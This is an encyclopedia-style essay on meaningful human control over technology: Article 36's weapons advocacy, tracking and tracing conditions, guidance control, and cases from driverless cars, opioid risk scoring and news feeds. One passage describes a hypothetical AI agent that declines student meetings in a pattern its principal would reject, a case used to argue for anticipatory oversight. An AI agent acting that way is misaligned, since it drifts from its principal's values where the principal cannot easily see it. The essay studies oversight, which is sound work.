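# Meaningful human control as a fair chance for human values to shape what technology does

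## The demand for meaningful human control and the conception examined here

Meaningful human control is the principle, in the ethics, law and design of technology, that people should keep the kind of control over technical systems that preserves human agency and responsibility. Having a person present, or giving them a button to press, is not enough. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical software and other automated systems. Some have also widened it to cover whose values shape what a machine does, as well as who supervises it.

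### Origins in the weapons debate

The phrase entered diplomacy through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". The next month, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence. According to the note, a drone that reports targets to a supervisor would be "only a small technical step" away from one that fires based on its own sensor data, and such attacks would be legal as long as the system properly assessed the rules of war.

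The promise and the doctrine note conflict less than they seem to, which worried Article 36. For every weapon anyone envisages, some human sets the parameters of the mission. If that counts as control, a promise of human control rules out almost nothing. Article 36 therefore asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and set out the requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome. On this account, control lapses once a system carries out several attacks that each require a fresh assessment of the target and its surroundings.

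In November 2013 the organisation Article 36 sent a memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, to delegates meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. It contains an early version of an example that discussions of meaningful human control have used ever since, in which a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is a "human in the loop", the usual term for someone whose action forms a step in an automated process, but a relay switch could do everything they do.

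The same memorandum describes weapons already in service that have no one in the loop at the moment of the strike. A commander positions the search area of a sensor-fused weapon shortly before launch. The weapon then attacks the first object that matches, for example, the heat signature of an armoured vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might match too. Any control the commander has comes from choosing a small area and a short time window, and from knowing what else is inside them. So having a person press a button at the moment of the strike is neither enough for control nor necessary for some degree of it.

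Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 reduced the demand to two premises in a briefing paper for the 2016 round of the Geneva talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who just presses "fire" when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in a substantive sense. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that these premises leave a great deal open. They treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states and others still had to work out a definition of the concept together. Article 36 (2016) likewise presented the phrase as a way to structure a debate and said it did not intend to end the debate.

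This openness helped the phrase spread. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, the opening chapter of a research handbook, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) explain why it appealed to many states that resisted a ban on autonomous weapons. The phrase left room for some autonomous functions, was understandable to people without technical training, and let diplomats avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. Article 36 (2024) still wants rules to start from human understanding and control of the process, because the same armed drone can be part of an autonomous weapons system in one configuration and not in another, depending on how human decisions relate to that process. But the phrase's openness also makes it vague. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the literature has converged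 on the claim that "mere" control is insufficient, while lawyers still dispute what would suffice.

### Why a place in the loop is not enough

In its plainest sense, control means getting a thing to do what one wants. The military-ethics explainer *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* adopts as the prerequisite for control the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 definition, under which A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. A therefore needs intentions about B's state and the ability to bring that state about. A driver controls a car in this way because, within the range of things cars normally do, the car goes where the driver steers it. Steering, approving and switching off are all forms of operational control, which is direct, moment-to-moment influence over a device.

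The person at the fire button seems to have control by Dennett's definition, because they can put the weapon into either of its two relevant states, fired or not fired. But they lack any basis for wanting one state over the other. "Meaningful" must therefore add more to "control" than greater causal power over the device.

The most influential attempt to say what it does add is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They begin by considering a person's presence in the loop. The person may be able to influence one part of a system but not another part that matters more morally. For instance, an operator who can abort a launch may have no say over which heat signatures the software counts as a tank. Or the person may have too little information, or too few options, for their influence to be worth much, as with the button-presser.

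The second reason applies even to people whose deliberate actions make a real difference to the outcome. They may still lack the psychological capacity to respond well in the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. The third reason comes from the law. Some kinds of legal liability require only a causal connection to the harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a court convicts whoever was nearest the machine when those conditions are not met, it treats that person unfairly, and the conviction may not stand. If it convicts no one, the result is a responsibility gap, in which a system has caused harm and no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

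Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control in the morally relevant sense requires that the system's behaviour vary with the relevant human reasons (the tracking condition) and that at least one person involved understand both the system and their own responsibility for it (the tracing condition). The controller need not be near the effect in space or time, and they reject the view that someone must always make a last-minute decision to launch each attack. On their account, operational control is one of several means to meaningful human control, and it is sometimes a poor one.

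### Cars, clinics and feeds

This argument does not require the technology to be a weapon. Santoni de Sio told Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum in *Book launch* (2024) that he and his colleagues gave more philosophical substance to a term already common in international law, believing it could guide the design of AI in many other domains.

Cars were an early and instructive case because the human in the loop is the driver. On 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner was driving in Florida and had switched on his Tesla's Autopilot ten seconds before a truck with a semi-trailer turned onto the road ahead. The car went under the trailer at full speed and Banner died. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) recounts the crash in an interview with David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction. Abbink says that in many accidents of this type, the human could not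 realistically have intervened in time. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the user, who then absorbs the blame as a crumple zone absorbs an impact. Simulation studies at Delft suggest that the public still holds the driver responsible, even when people know that the driver could not reasonably have been expected to cope.

In medicine, reaction time is less often the obstacle. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, discuss NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. The doctor formally decides whether to prescribe. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score takes on legal liability and may lose the right to practise, so doctors have little real freedom to disagree with the system. The patient, who will live with the pain, is not in the loop.

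Recommender systems, which choose what people see on a platform, differ most from the original picture of human control. Abbink and colleagues note that such systems sometimes process too much data too quickly for any human to monitor. No one approves each item in a feed as an operator might approve a strike. Engineers, managers, advertisers and regulators all influence the system indirectly, while users and bystanders have the most at stake.

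Cases like these are why the literature has moved from devices to socio-technical systems, meaning technologies together with the people, organisations, rules and practices in which they work. In NarxCare's case, the system includes both the software that gives advice and the liability rules that make the advice hard to refuse. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio infer that control over technology concerns power relations between people and institutions as well as the relation between one person and one machine. More people therefore have to be considered. *Leading the design & development of systems under meaningful human control*, from TU Delft's research centre on the subject, counts bystanders and policy makers, along with users, designers and organisations, among those who need the right amount of knowledge, time and responsibility.

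Abbink and colleagues find two ideals in the current concept of meaningful human control. The moral ideal is that individuals should keep control, and with it responsibility, inside complex technical systems. It comes from the old debate about whether people can be free and responsible if physical laws, genes or upbringing determine what they do. The political ideal is that society should keep some control over the direction of technology. It opposes the doctrine that technology itself determines how people live. A hospital could serve the moral ideal and neglect the political one if it trained each of its surgeons to fully understand and answer for a surgical robot, but gave patients and the public no say in what the robot is for.

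### A wider conception

The conception of meaningful human control examined from here on gives the political ideal much more weight. On this conception, people control a technology when they have a fair capacity and opportunity to see their values and interests reflected in how it behaves, and when no one can manipulate them by offering an illusion of control. Closely related ideas have been published. Santoni de Sio's 2024 book *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* devotes a chapter to the social dimensions of control, and Pozzi and Santoni de Sio hold that the relevant people, including patients, need to see their reasons reflected in a system's behaviour.

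If a company runs driverless taxis on a street, the residents have no way to drive or stop them. But if the residents have a fair say in how fast the taxis pass the primary school, and the taxis drive accordingly, then on the wider conception the residents have some control over the taxis, even though they have no operational control. The button-presser has no control in this wider sense, despite being able to fire the weapon.

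The reflection part of the definition concerns the machine's behaviour. The taxis' speed reflects the residents' concern for their children if a different concern would have led to a different speed. If the company chose slow driving only to save battery power, the residents are lucky, but the speed does not reflect their concern. The definition includes both values and interests because the two can differ. Values are what people think matters, while interests are whatever makes their lives go better or worse, including things they have never thought about, such as tyre dust in the air.

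Capacity and opportunity concern the people. Capacity is what a person is able to understand, decide, express and do. A resident who cannot follow the company's proposal, or who no longer trusts herself to speak in public, lacks some capacity. Opportunity consists of the external circumstances that let her use the capacity she has: time, information, real options, standing and freedom from threat. Her neighbour may be articulate and well informed but still have no influence because the company holds its only public meeting during his shift. Both terms already appeared in the conditions for criminal responsibility, where they help determine whether a court may blame someone, but here they determine whether someone had a share in control in the first place.

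"Fair" describes the capacity and the opportunity, so the definition does not require that every resident get their way. The residents will disagree, since some of them want to get to work quickly, and no single speed for the taxis will suit everyone. A resident whose view loses may still have had a fair chance. But if the owners of the largest houses have most of the chance to influence the taxis, the definition is not met, even if everyone on the street has some chance and most people like the resulting speed. The word "fair" alone gives little guidance on how equal the chances must be.

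The bar on manipulation concerns what people believe about their own influence. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *responsibility and the illusion of control* (2015) describes a car that silently softens the driver's push on the brake when the driver hits it too hard. The piece acknowledges that such a design is easy to argue for, since people who think they are in control are likely to feel safer and to take more responsibility for what the car does. The wider conception rules out such manipulation even where the results are good. Its condition is that no one *can* manipulate people in this way, which is stronger than saying that no one does. A taxi company would therefore fail the condition if it could disconnect the residents' votes from the taxis' speed and leave the ballot box in place to keep them quiet, even if it never did so.

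## What it means for values to be reflected in behaviour

On the wider conception, a taxi's speed reflects the residents' concern for their children if a different concern would have led to a different speed. This test comes from a theory the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in the 1990s about what kind of control people need over their actions to be morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later extended the theory from individual people to machines and the organisations around them.

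### Guidance control

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) say that a person has "guidance control" over an action when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a phobia. It is responsive to reasons if it produces different behaviour when the relevant reasons are different.

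An agoraphobic may see that someone in the street needs help, and agree that he ought to go out, but stay indoors because of his phobia. The phobia would have kept him inside almost whatever was happening in the street, so he has an excuse that a lazy neighbour lacks. A brainwashed person has a different excuse, because although she may respond to reasons very well, the process that produces her actions isn't her own. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. They see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects, and they have evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result.

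The word "moderately" reflects a compromise between two standards of responsibility. Requiring people to act on every sufficient reason would excuse anyone who gave in to temptation, while requiring only that they would act on some reason, however bizarre, would excuse almost nobody. Fischer and Ravizza therefore separate recognising reasons from acting on them, and demand more of the first than of the second.

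Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out the two requirements. A mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons if, with the same kind of mechanism at work, there are possible situations in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and those situations form an understandable pattern. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would presumably have recognised a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy. But if she would not have recognised $6 million as a reason too, the pattern makes no sense, and we should doubt that she was responsible for buying the ticket. The requirement for acting on reasons is much weaker. A mechanism is weakly reactive if there is at least one possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to act otherwise and acts otherwise for that reason.

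These what-if questions help reveal what the actual mechanism is like. The person need not be able to bring about the other situations, just as the ticket buyer need not be able to set the price. Likewise, one can ask how the taxis would drive if the residents cared about something else, even if the residents can't choose what they care about.

### From one mind to a socio-technical system

To extend Fischer and Ravizza's account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start with a view from cognitive science that the human mind reaches beyond the brain into the tools people use. If that is right, an autonomous weapon or car can be part of the process through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a mind would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different, and one can then ask the same about the whole process, including operators, interfaces and software.

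To make "responsive" more exact, they turn to Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge and an example about tennis. A viewer sees that Federer is close to beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final, leaves to get coffee, and comes back to see Federer serving for the match. She switches off, certain that he is this year's champion. But rain had stopped play while she was out, and the BBC was showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and well grounded, but it isn't knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick requires that a belief track the fact, which means that the person would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

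Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this requirement twice. The people who use a system must be able to track the world through it. For example, they should believe there are children at a target if and only if there are. The system must also track the people's moral reasons and act on them, changing what it does when those reasons change. Their tracking condition therefore requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the relevant human moral reasons, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the people and the effects. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own becomes the tracing condition.

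Tracking is a property of the people and the device together, so the same device can pass in one setting and fail in another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. It works for a crew who know about the error and correct for it, but it misleads a new crew.

Tracking is also selective. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to a thermometer, whose mercury column moves with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes. A person who changes jobs whenever the salary is higher, and for no other reason, tracks money and not how rewarding the work is. So to find out what a system tracks, we need to know which changes it does not respond to as well as which it does.

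A system's behaviour reflects a person's value if it fits that value and if the same system would have behaved differently, in a way that fitted her other value, had she held a different one on the matter. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. The definition also works for interests, but an interest can change without its owner noticing. If a resident develops asthma, for instance, her interest in clean air grows whether or not she connects her cough with the traffic.

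Pozzi and Santoni de Sio point out that a system can track people's reasons only if those reasons are available to it. They describe a woman with endometriosis whom a hospital discharged after NarxCare gave her a high score for opioid risk. Nobody let her explain her situation. It later turned out that her pet's medication was in her record and had contributed to the score. Her score, and therefore her treatment, depended partly on the pet's prescriptions but not on anything she could have told the doctors about her pain.

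A system can reflect people's values perfectly and still do wrong, because tracking connects its behaviour to those values but does not improve them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. The weapon tracks the commander's reasons, but those reasons are bad, and the commander is plainly culpable.

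### Matches that fall short of reflection

A system's behaviour can suit people without depending on their values. For example, driverless taxis might go slowly only to save battery power, which happens to suit people who want safer streets. Similarly, someone who unknowingly watches a recording of last year's Wimbledon final can be right about this year's champion only because the same player won again. Such coincidences are hard to detect because nothing looks wrong until circumstances change.

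Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a well-known case from machine learning. A program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new pictures correctly. But it was tracking snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures and absent from the husky ones. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Fixed rules are a subtler case because they often reflect people's values at first. Suppose the taxi company sets a limit of 20 km/h after the residents ask for one, and writes it permanently into the software. The limit initially reflects what the residents want, since a different request would have produced a different limit. Ten years later, the school has moved away and most of the residents would prefer faster taxis, but the limit stays. It no longer depends on their values, even though it came from them. This is why Pozzi and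 Santoni de Sio require behaviour to vary dynamically with people's reasons. The requirement still allows stable rules. If the residents can reopen the question and choose to keep the limit, it continues to reflect their values, even though the taxis' speed never changes.

Obeying commands is also not always enough for a technology to reflect human values. In a fatal crash in 2016, the sensors of a Tesla Model S driving on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, observe that in a limited sense the driver controlled the car throughout, since it would have stopped if he had pressed the brake in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention because it did not detect the lorry and could not tell that he was in no position to step in. A better system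 might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he failed to respond to its warnings.

### An illustration: the "less outrage" setting

The numbers in this example are invented. Two news apps, A and B, each have a "less outrage" setting with three positions. A tester looks at 1,000 items in each app at each position and counts how many are angry attacks on somebody.

| Position of the setting | Outrage items in app A | Outrage items in app B |
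|---|---|---|
| Off | 40% | 10% |
| Medium | 25% | 10% |
| High | 10% | 10% |

Moving the setting from off to high lowers the share of outrage by 30 percentage points in app A and by nothing in app B. (With samples of this size, chance alone often shifts a 10% share by a point or two, so results of 9%, 11% and 10% for app B would mean the same thing.)

Dana dislikes outrage and keeps the setting on high. Both apps show her 10% outrage, so they suit her equally well, and as long as she leaves the setting alone, she can't tell from her feed which kind of app she has. The apps differ in what they would have shown her if she had been another sort of reader. Her brother Omar enjoys a heated argument and leaves the setting off. App A shows him 40% outrage and app B shows him 10%, the same as Dana.

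Suppose app B shows little outrage because the company's advertisers dislike seeing their products next to angry posts. If the advertisers stopped minding, the share of outrage might rise to 40% with Dana's setting still on high. The feed follows the advertisers' preferences, and Dana benefits because she happens to share them. Some real products have controls like app B's.

Suppose a third app, C, has a setting that removes posts with capital letters and rows of exclamation marks. Turning it up reduces these posts from 20% of the feed to 2%, but the share of outrage stays at 40% because calmly written attacks take their place. The setting resembles the wolf detector because it responds to a feature that often accompanies outrage, rather than to the outrage Dana objected to.

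The table covers only part of the path from Dana's values to her feed. Her dislike of outrage has to lead her to choose a position for the setting, and that position has to change the feed. If she never finds the setting, her feed doesn't depend on her dislike of outrage, even in app A, where the setting works. A company that tests only whether the setting works will miss this failure.

### Near and distant reasons

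Dana's reason for moving the setting is probably part of a larger one, perhaps wanting to stay informed about politics without coming to despise people who vote differently. The Tesla driver likewise had an intention about the controls at each moment and a broader intention to get home alive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does. The closest are intentions to brake, accelerate or steer. Next come plans, such as driving home. The most distant are values and the norms of a society, such as traffic law or the duty to help accident victims.

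The scale combines two older ideas. The traffic psychologist John Michon distinguished in 1985 between operating a vehicle, manoeuvring it in traffic and planning the trip. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find his model too permissive, since it could count a person as in control merely because the car follows a very general plan by processes the person doesn't understand. The model also covers only the driver. They take the second idea from the philosophy of action, which holds that one movement can have many reasons nested inside each other. A driver's right turn can be explained by the aims of leaving the motorway, getting home, being in bed early and doing well at work the next day.

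Distant reasons usually come earlier than near ones and are more complex. The distinction depends on their order rather than on how much time passes. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a near reason, even if the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

People can have distant reasons without any near ones. Train passengers, for example, plan to reach a certain place at a certain time but form no intentions about speed or braking. If the train takes them there because the railway responds to such plans, the tracking condition is met for those plans. Legislators, road designers and whole societies also have reasons at the far end of the scale, and a vehicle can respond to these reasons through its programming, the layout of the road and the law. On this account, several parties can control one vehicle at once, including a company, a state or the residents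 of the taxi street. Influence at this distance is looser than steering, and one can doubt that it should be called control, but it can satisfy the tracking condition.

More automation can therefore also mean more control. A car that recognises danger by itself serves the driver's wish to arrive safely better than one that brakes only when the driver presses the pedal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple policy in which such a car responds to the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. They illustrate it with two fictional drivers who come upon the same wrecked car on a foggy night. Lucy has chosen to drive manually and can't see the wreck. Her car overrides her steering and swerves around it, because she wants to get home safely even more than she wants to go straight ahead. John sees the wreck and wants to drive past it. His car takes over the steering and pedals,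 pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home.

Lucy's car serves her own deeper purpose, but John's serves the victims and the law against his will. This makes it harder to say that John is in control, though society may be. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't insist on this policy and note that a different one could give priority to the driver's freedom. Which reasons should prevail is disputed. Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for meaningful human control* that if tracking is meant to determine who is responsible, the framework can't be combined with moral theories on which reasons are the same for everyone.

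Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that a system can track duties of rescue even though cars don't understand them, because the responsiveness can come from the human parts of the system or from clever design. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that planners give a separate lane to cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Such a car may still be under meaningful human control, because the planners know why cyclists matter and the car only has to stay in its lane.

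Distant reasons become harder to keep in view when an AI agent carries out a long series of actions on someone's behalf. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Every meeting it declines in a given week has a sensible justification, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. The group leader cares a great deal about mentoring and would object to the pattern, though she might have approved each refusal individually. Human assistants pick up such commitments from training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent's principal, the person it acts for, has to state these commitments in advance and revise them after looking at what the agent did. Judging actions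 one at a time can therefore give the wrong answer about whether a system reflects someone's values.

### How much responsiveness is enough

No system responds to every change in everyone's values, and one that did would be unbearable. But it isn't enough that a system would respond in a single imaginable case. Fischer and Ravizza accept a single case as enough for acting on reasons, because they believe that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Many commentators reject this even for people. There is even less reason to believe it of machines, since a car that brakes for lorries may fail to brake for bicycles.

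Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, offer a way to measure how responsive someone is to reasons. In their example, Marcia and Thomas have each promised to collect a friend from the airport, but both stay on the couch, Marcia because she is depressed and Thomas because a favourite film is on. Either would get up for a million dollars or a fire, so both respond to reasons to some degree. But Thomas would have gone if the film had been slightly duller, whereas Marcia's circumstances would have had to be very different. They conclude that the smaller the change needed to alter what someone does, the more responsive that person is. They also consider the range of reasons a person recognises and how intelligible the pattern of those reasons is.

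The same applies to technology. A news app that reduces outrage only after 100,000 users have deleted their accounts responds to its users roughly as Marcia responds to a fire, whereas App A responds to a tap. If another app's share of outrage went from 40% to 10% and back to 35% as the user turned the setting up, it would also respond to small changes, but in a pattern as baffling as the ticket buyer's, and Dana could not use it to get what she wants.

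Someone can respond well to reasons overall and still be unable to recognise a particular one. Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except for one person, whose pain he is incapable of seeing as a reason. Because he responds so well to everyone else's pain, he seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for responsibility, yet it seems wrong to hold him responsible for slapping that one person. If we said instead that such an odd pattern fails the conditions, he wouldn't be responsible for slapping anyone. One remedy they consider is to also require that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present in the case.

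This requirement is essential for systems that serve many people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that app A's setting works only for posts in English, and that 5% of its users read it in Tamil. If every user moved the setting from off to high, the average share of outrage would fall from 40% to 11.5%, but the Tamil readers would still see 40%. Their feeds would not reflect their wishes at all, and the improvement in other users' feeds can't make up for that.

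Because the definition concerns behaviour, one can check for such gaps without examining the software's inner workings. *CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes a framework for doing this with vision language models, which process images together with text, when they make driving decisions. The framework tests whether the decisions vary in a systematic and interpretable way with human reasons that the tester states explicitly. The test covers only the reasons that someone has thought to state, so it could miss the equivalent of Tony's one exception.

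A system is responsive enough if realistic changes in people's values would change its behaviour in a direction those people could understand, and if this holds for each group whose values are at stake. How reliably it must respond depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a probabilistic system can qualify if it meets a reasonable threshold for its purpose, and they expect a care robot to be more sensitive to signs of distress than a shop robot. App A on its highest setting still shows a quarter as much outrage as it does with the setting off. That may be good enough for an evening's reading, but a taxi that slowed down outside the school on only three mornings out of four would not be reliable enough.

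## Whose values count, and what happens when they conflict

The speed of a driverless taxi can reflect a resident's concern for her children, a passenger's wish to get to work or the company's interest in saving power, but often it can't reflect all of them. Anyone who wants technology to reflect human values therefore has to decide whose values it should respond to and what it should do when those values conflict.

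### Which humans

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as a way to uncover the human will behind a system, "such as that of designers, legislators, or decision-makers". This list leaves out almost everyone on the taxi street, though it makes sense if the aim is to find out who must answer for an accident, since the people it names shaped the system.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio count patients among the relevant people, along with developers, doctors and managers. Their example of NarxCare, an opioid risk score, shows how much these groups' aims can differ. Managers who want fewer opioid prescriptions can call the system a success when prescriptions fall, even if patients who lose their medication turn to illicit drugs. Rural patients have a different complaint, which is that a long journey to a doctor or pharmacy raises their score. Distance counts because people who misuse opioids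 may travel to find a willing prescriber, but rural patients have to travel far for any care. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report that 20% of the patients flagged for apparently going from doctor to doctor for opioids turned out to have cancer.

They settle this conflict by appealing to the political philosopher Michael Walzer's view that each sphere of life has its own standards. Healthcare, for example, exists for patients, so it is wrong to judge it mainly by cost. This approach helps where people agree on what an activity is for, but it helps less with a street, which has no single purpose.

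Designers may also overlook some of the people affected. In *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) point out that most recommender systems target adults, although children use them too. Designers who take children into account must consider education and development as well as what the user wants to watch, and the parents have a stake too. Kuilman and colleagues observe that a design usually reflects what a particular group of stakeholders thought relevant, which may differ from what is actually relevant. Whoever chooses whom to consult therefore has some influence over the result.

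On the wider conception, the natural test of whose values count is whether the system's behaviour makes a person's life better or worse. Residents pass this test even if they never take a taxi. Designers and managers also pass, since their jobs depend on the system, but their power over it gives their values no extra weight. Residents should listen to an engineer about how far a taxi travels before it stops, because she knows this better than they do, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to decide how much risk to their children is acceptable.

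### What moves people and what counts in favour

The difference between values and interests resembles one philosophers draw between two kinds of reasons. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On an influential account by Donald Davidson, it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting, and most philosophers take it to be a fact.

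In *Reasons for meaningful human control* (2022), the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp illustrates the difference between motivating and normative reasons with Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. That belief and desire give her a motivating reason. If the day stays dry, she has no normative reason, because nothing counts in favour of carrying the umbrella. Conversely, a resident's interest in clean air gives her a normative reason to want fewer taxis, even if it doesn't motivate her.

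Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's framework requires systems to track "reasons", and most later work has taken this to mean something like people's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that it should mean normative reasons. The framework borrows its idea of control from theories of moral responsibility, which excuse a drug addict with irresistible cravings. The addict has motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one, but she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would be in control of her drug-taking. So these theories must be about normative reasons, and Veluwenkamp concludes that the same should hold for control over machines.

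Kozlovski doubts that this works for every system. Suppose a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has very good reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Yet it seems right for the car to refuse if someone tells it to drive over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. Kozlovski considers a remedy from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in which designers set explicit moral boundaries for a system's operation. These boundaries could keep the car off lawns except in emergencies and prevent it from judging its passengers' destinations. The car would then not protect the gambler's child, who would have to rely on other people or the law.

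The wider conception needs both kinds of reason. A system that tracked only what was truly good for people might improve their lives, but they would have no control over it, because their own opinions would make no difference to what it did. A system that tracked only what moved people would serve an addict's craving and a neighbour's desire for revenge. A reasonable compromise is to let people's own values, including some mistaken ones, guide the system within limits that protect everyone's important interests. People will disagree about those limits too, so they need some way to influence them.

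### Can normative reasons show who is in control?

Having argued that systems should track normative reasons, Veluwenkamp derives a problem from this conclusion. His argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that role.

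It follows that the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

A reason is agent-neutral if it doesn't depend on who has it. Suppose a woman has a reason to visit her mother. If the reason is that this is *her* mother, it is agent-relative, because a stranger wouldn't have it. If the reason is the happiness the visit would produce, it is agent-neutral, and visiting someone else would be just as good if it produced as much. Classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to bring about as much happiness as possible, makes all moral reasons agent-neutral.

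Veluwenkamp supports the first premise by noting that people began to demand meaningful human control because they worried about responsibility gaps. Suppose we counted a weapon as under control whenever it minimised casualties. The goal may be admirable, but we couldn't use this definition to determine whom to hold responsible for an unjust death. He supports the second premise by quoting defenders of the framework, who say that finding out whose reasons a system responds to helps determine who controls it. For the third, he asks us to suppose utilitarianism is true. The designer and the operator of a self-driving car then have exactly the same moral reasons, so a car that responds to the operator's reasons also responds to the designer's and everyone else's.

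The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to theories on which *all* reasons are agent-neutral. If some reasons belong to particular people, we could still tell who controls a system by whose reasons it responds to. That may not help much in practice, since many other moral theories also treat a large share of reasons as agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the framework could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but would then have to reject many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which are states of mind and so always belong to someone, but would lose the support of the theories of responsibility that made the framework plausible. He prefers to give up the second premise. In his view, systems should track the good reasons, whoever has them, and the tracing condition alone should determine who is responsible.

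Baum and colleagues offer another reply. In their example, an AI agent handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. She has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to mentor particular students as their supervisor. These duties may ultimately rest on reasons that everyone has, but they become her reasons because they enter her instructions to the agent through her roles. Baum and colleagues accept that their framework therefore applies only when someone with such a role has delegated the task. The reply is also limited because the students' need for supervision affects the agent only through her duty to them. It explains how she can be in control but does not show that the students have any share in that control.

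We can use the wider conception's own test for reflection to find out who has a share in control. Suppose children's safety is a reason for everyone to want slow taxis, but the taxis drive slowly only because the company cares about safety. The residents then have no control over the speed, even though it serves a reason they share with the company. This test is in effect a return to motivating reasons, and it has the drawback Veluwenkamp mentions, that we can no longer infer from tracking who is to blame. But this seems right for the residents, who can have a say in the speed without being responsible for a crash that faulty brakes cause.

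### When the reasons don't settle the matter

Even when a designer knows whose reasons matter, those reasons may not determine what the system should do. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone must choose between careers in law and as a clarinettist, and neither is better for them. The two careers aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the choice, and usually it wouldn't. There are good reasons for each career, but no common unit for comparing them.

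Kozlovski thinks such cases are common and may include decisions about business loans, hiring and organ transplants. Software already advises people on similarly serious questions, such as whether a defendant in an American court is likely to reoffend or whether a Dutch family's application for child benefits is fraudulent.

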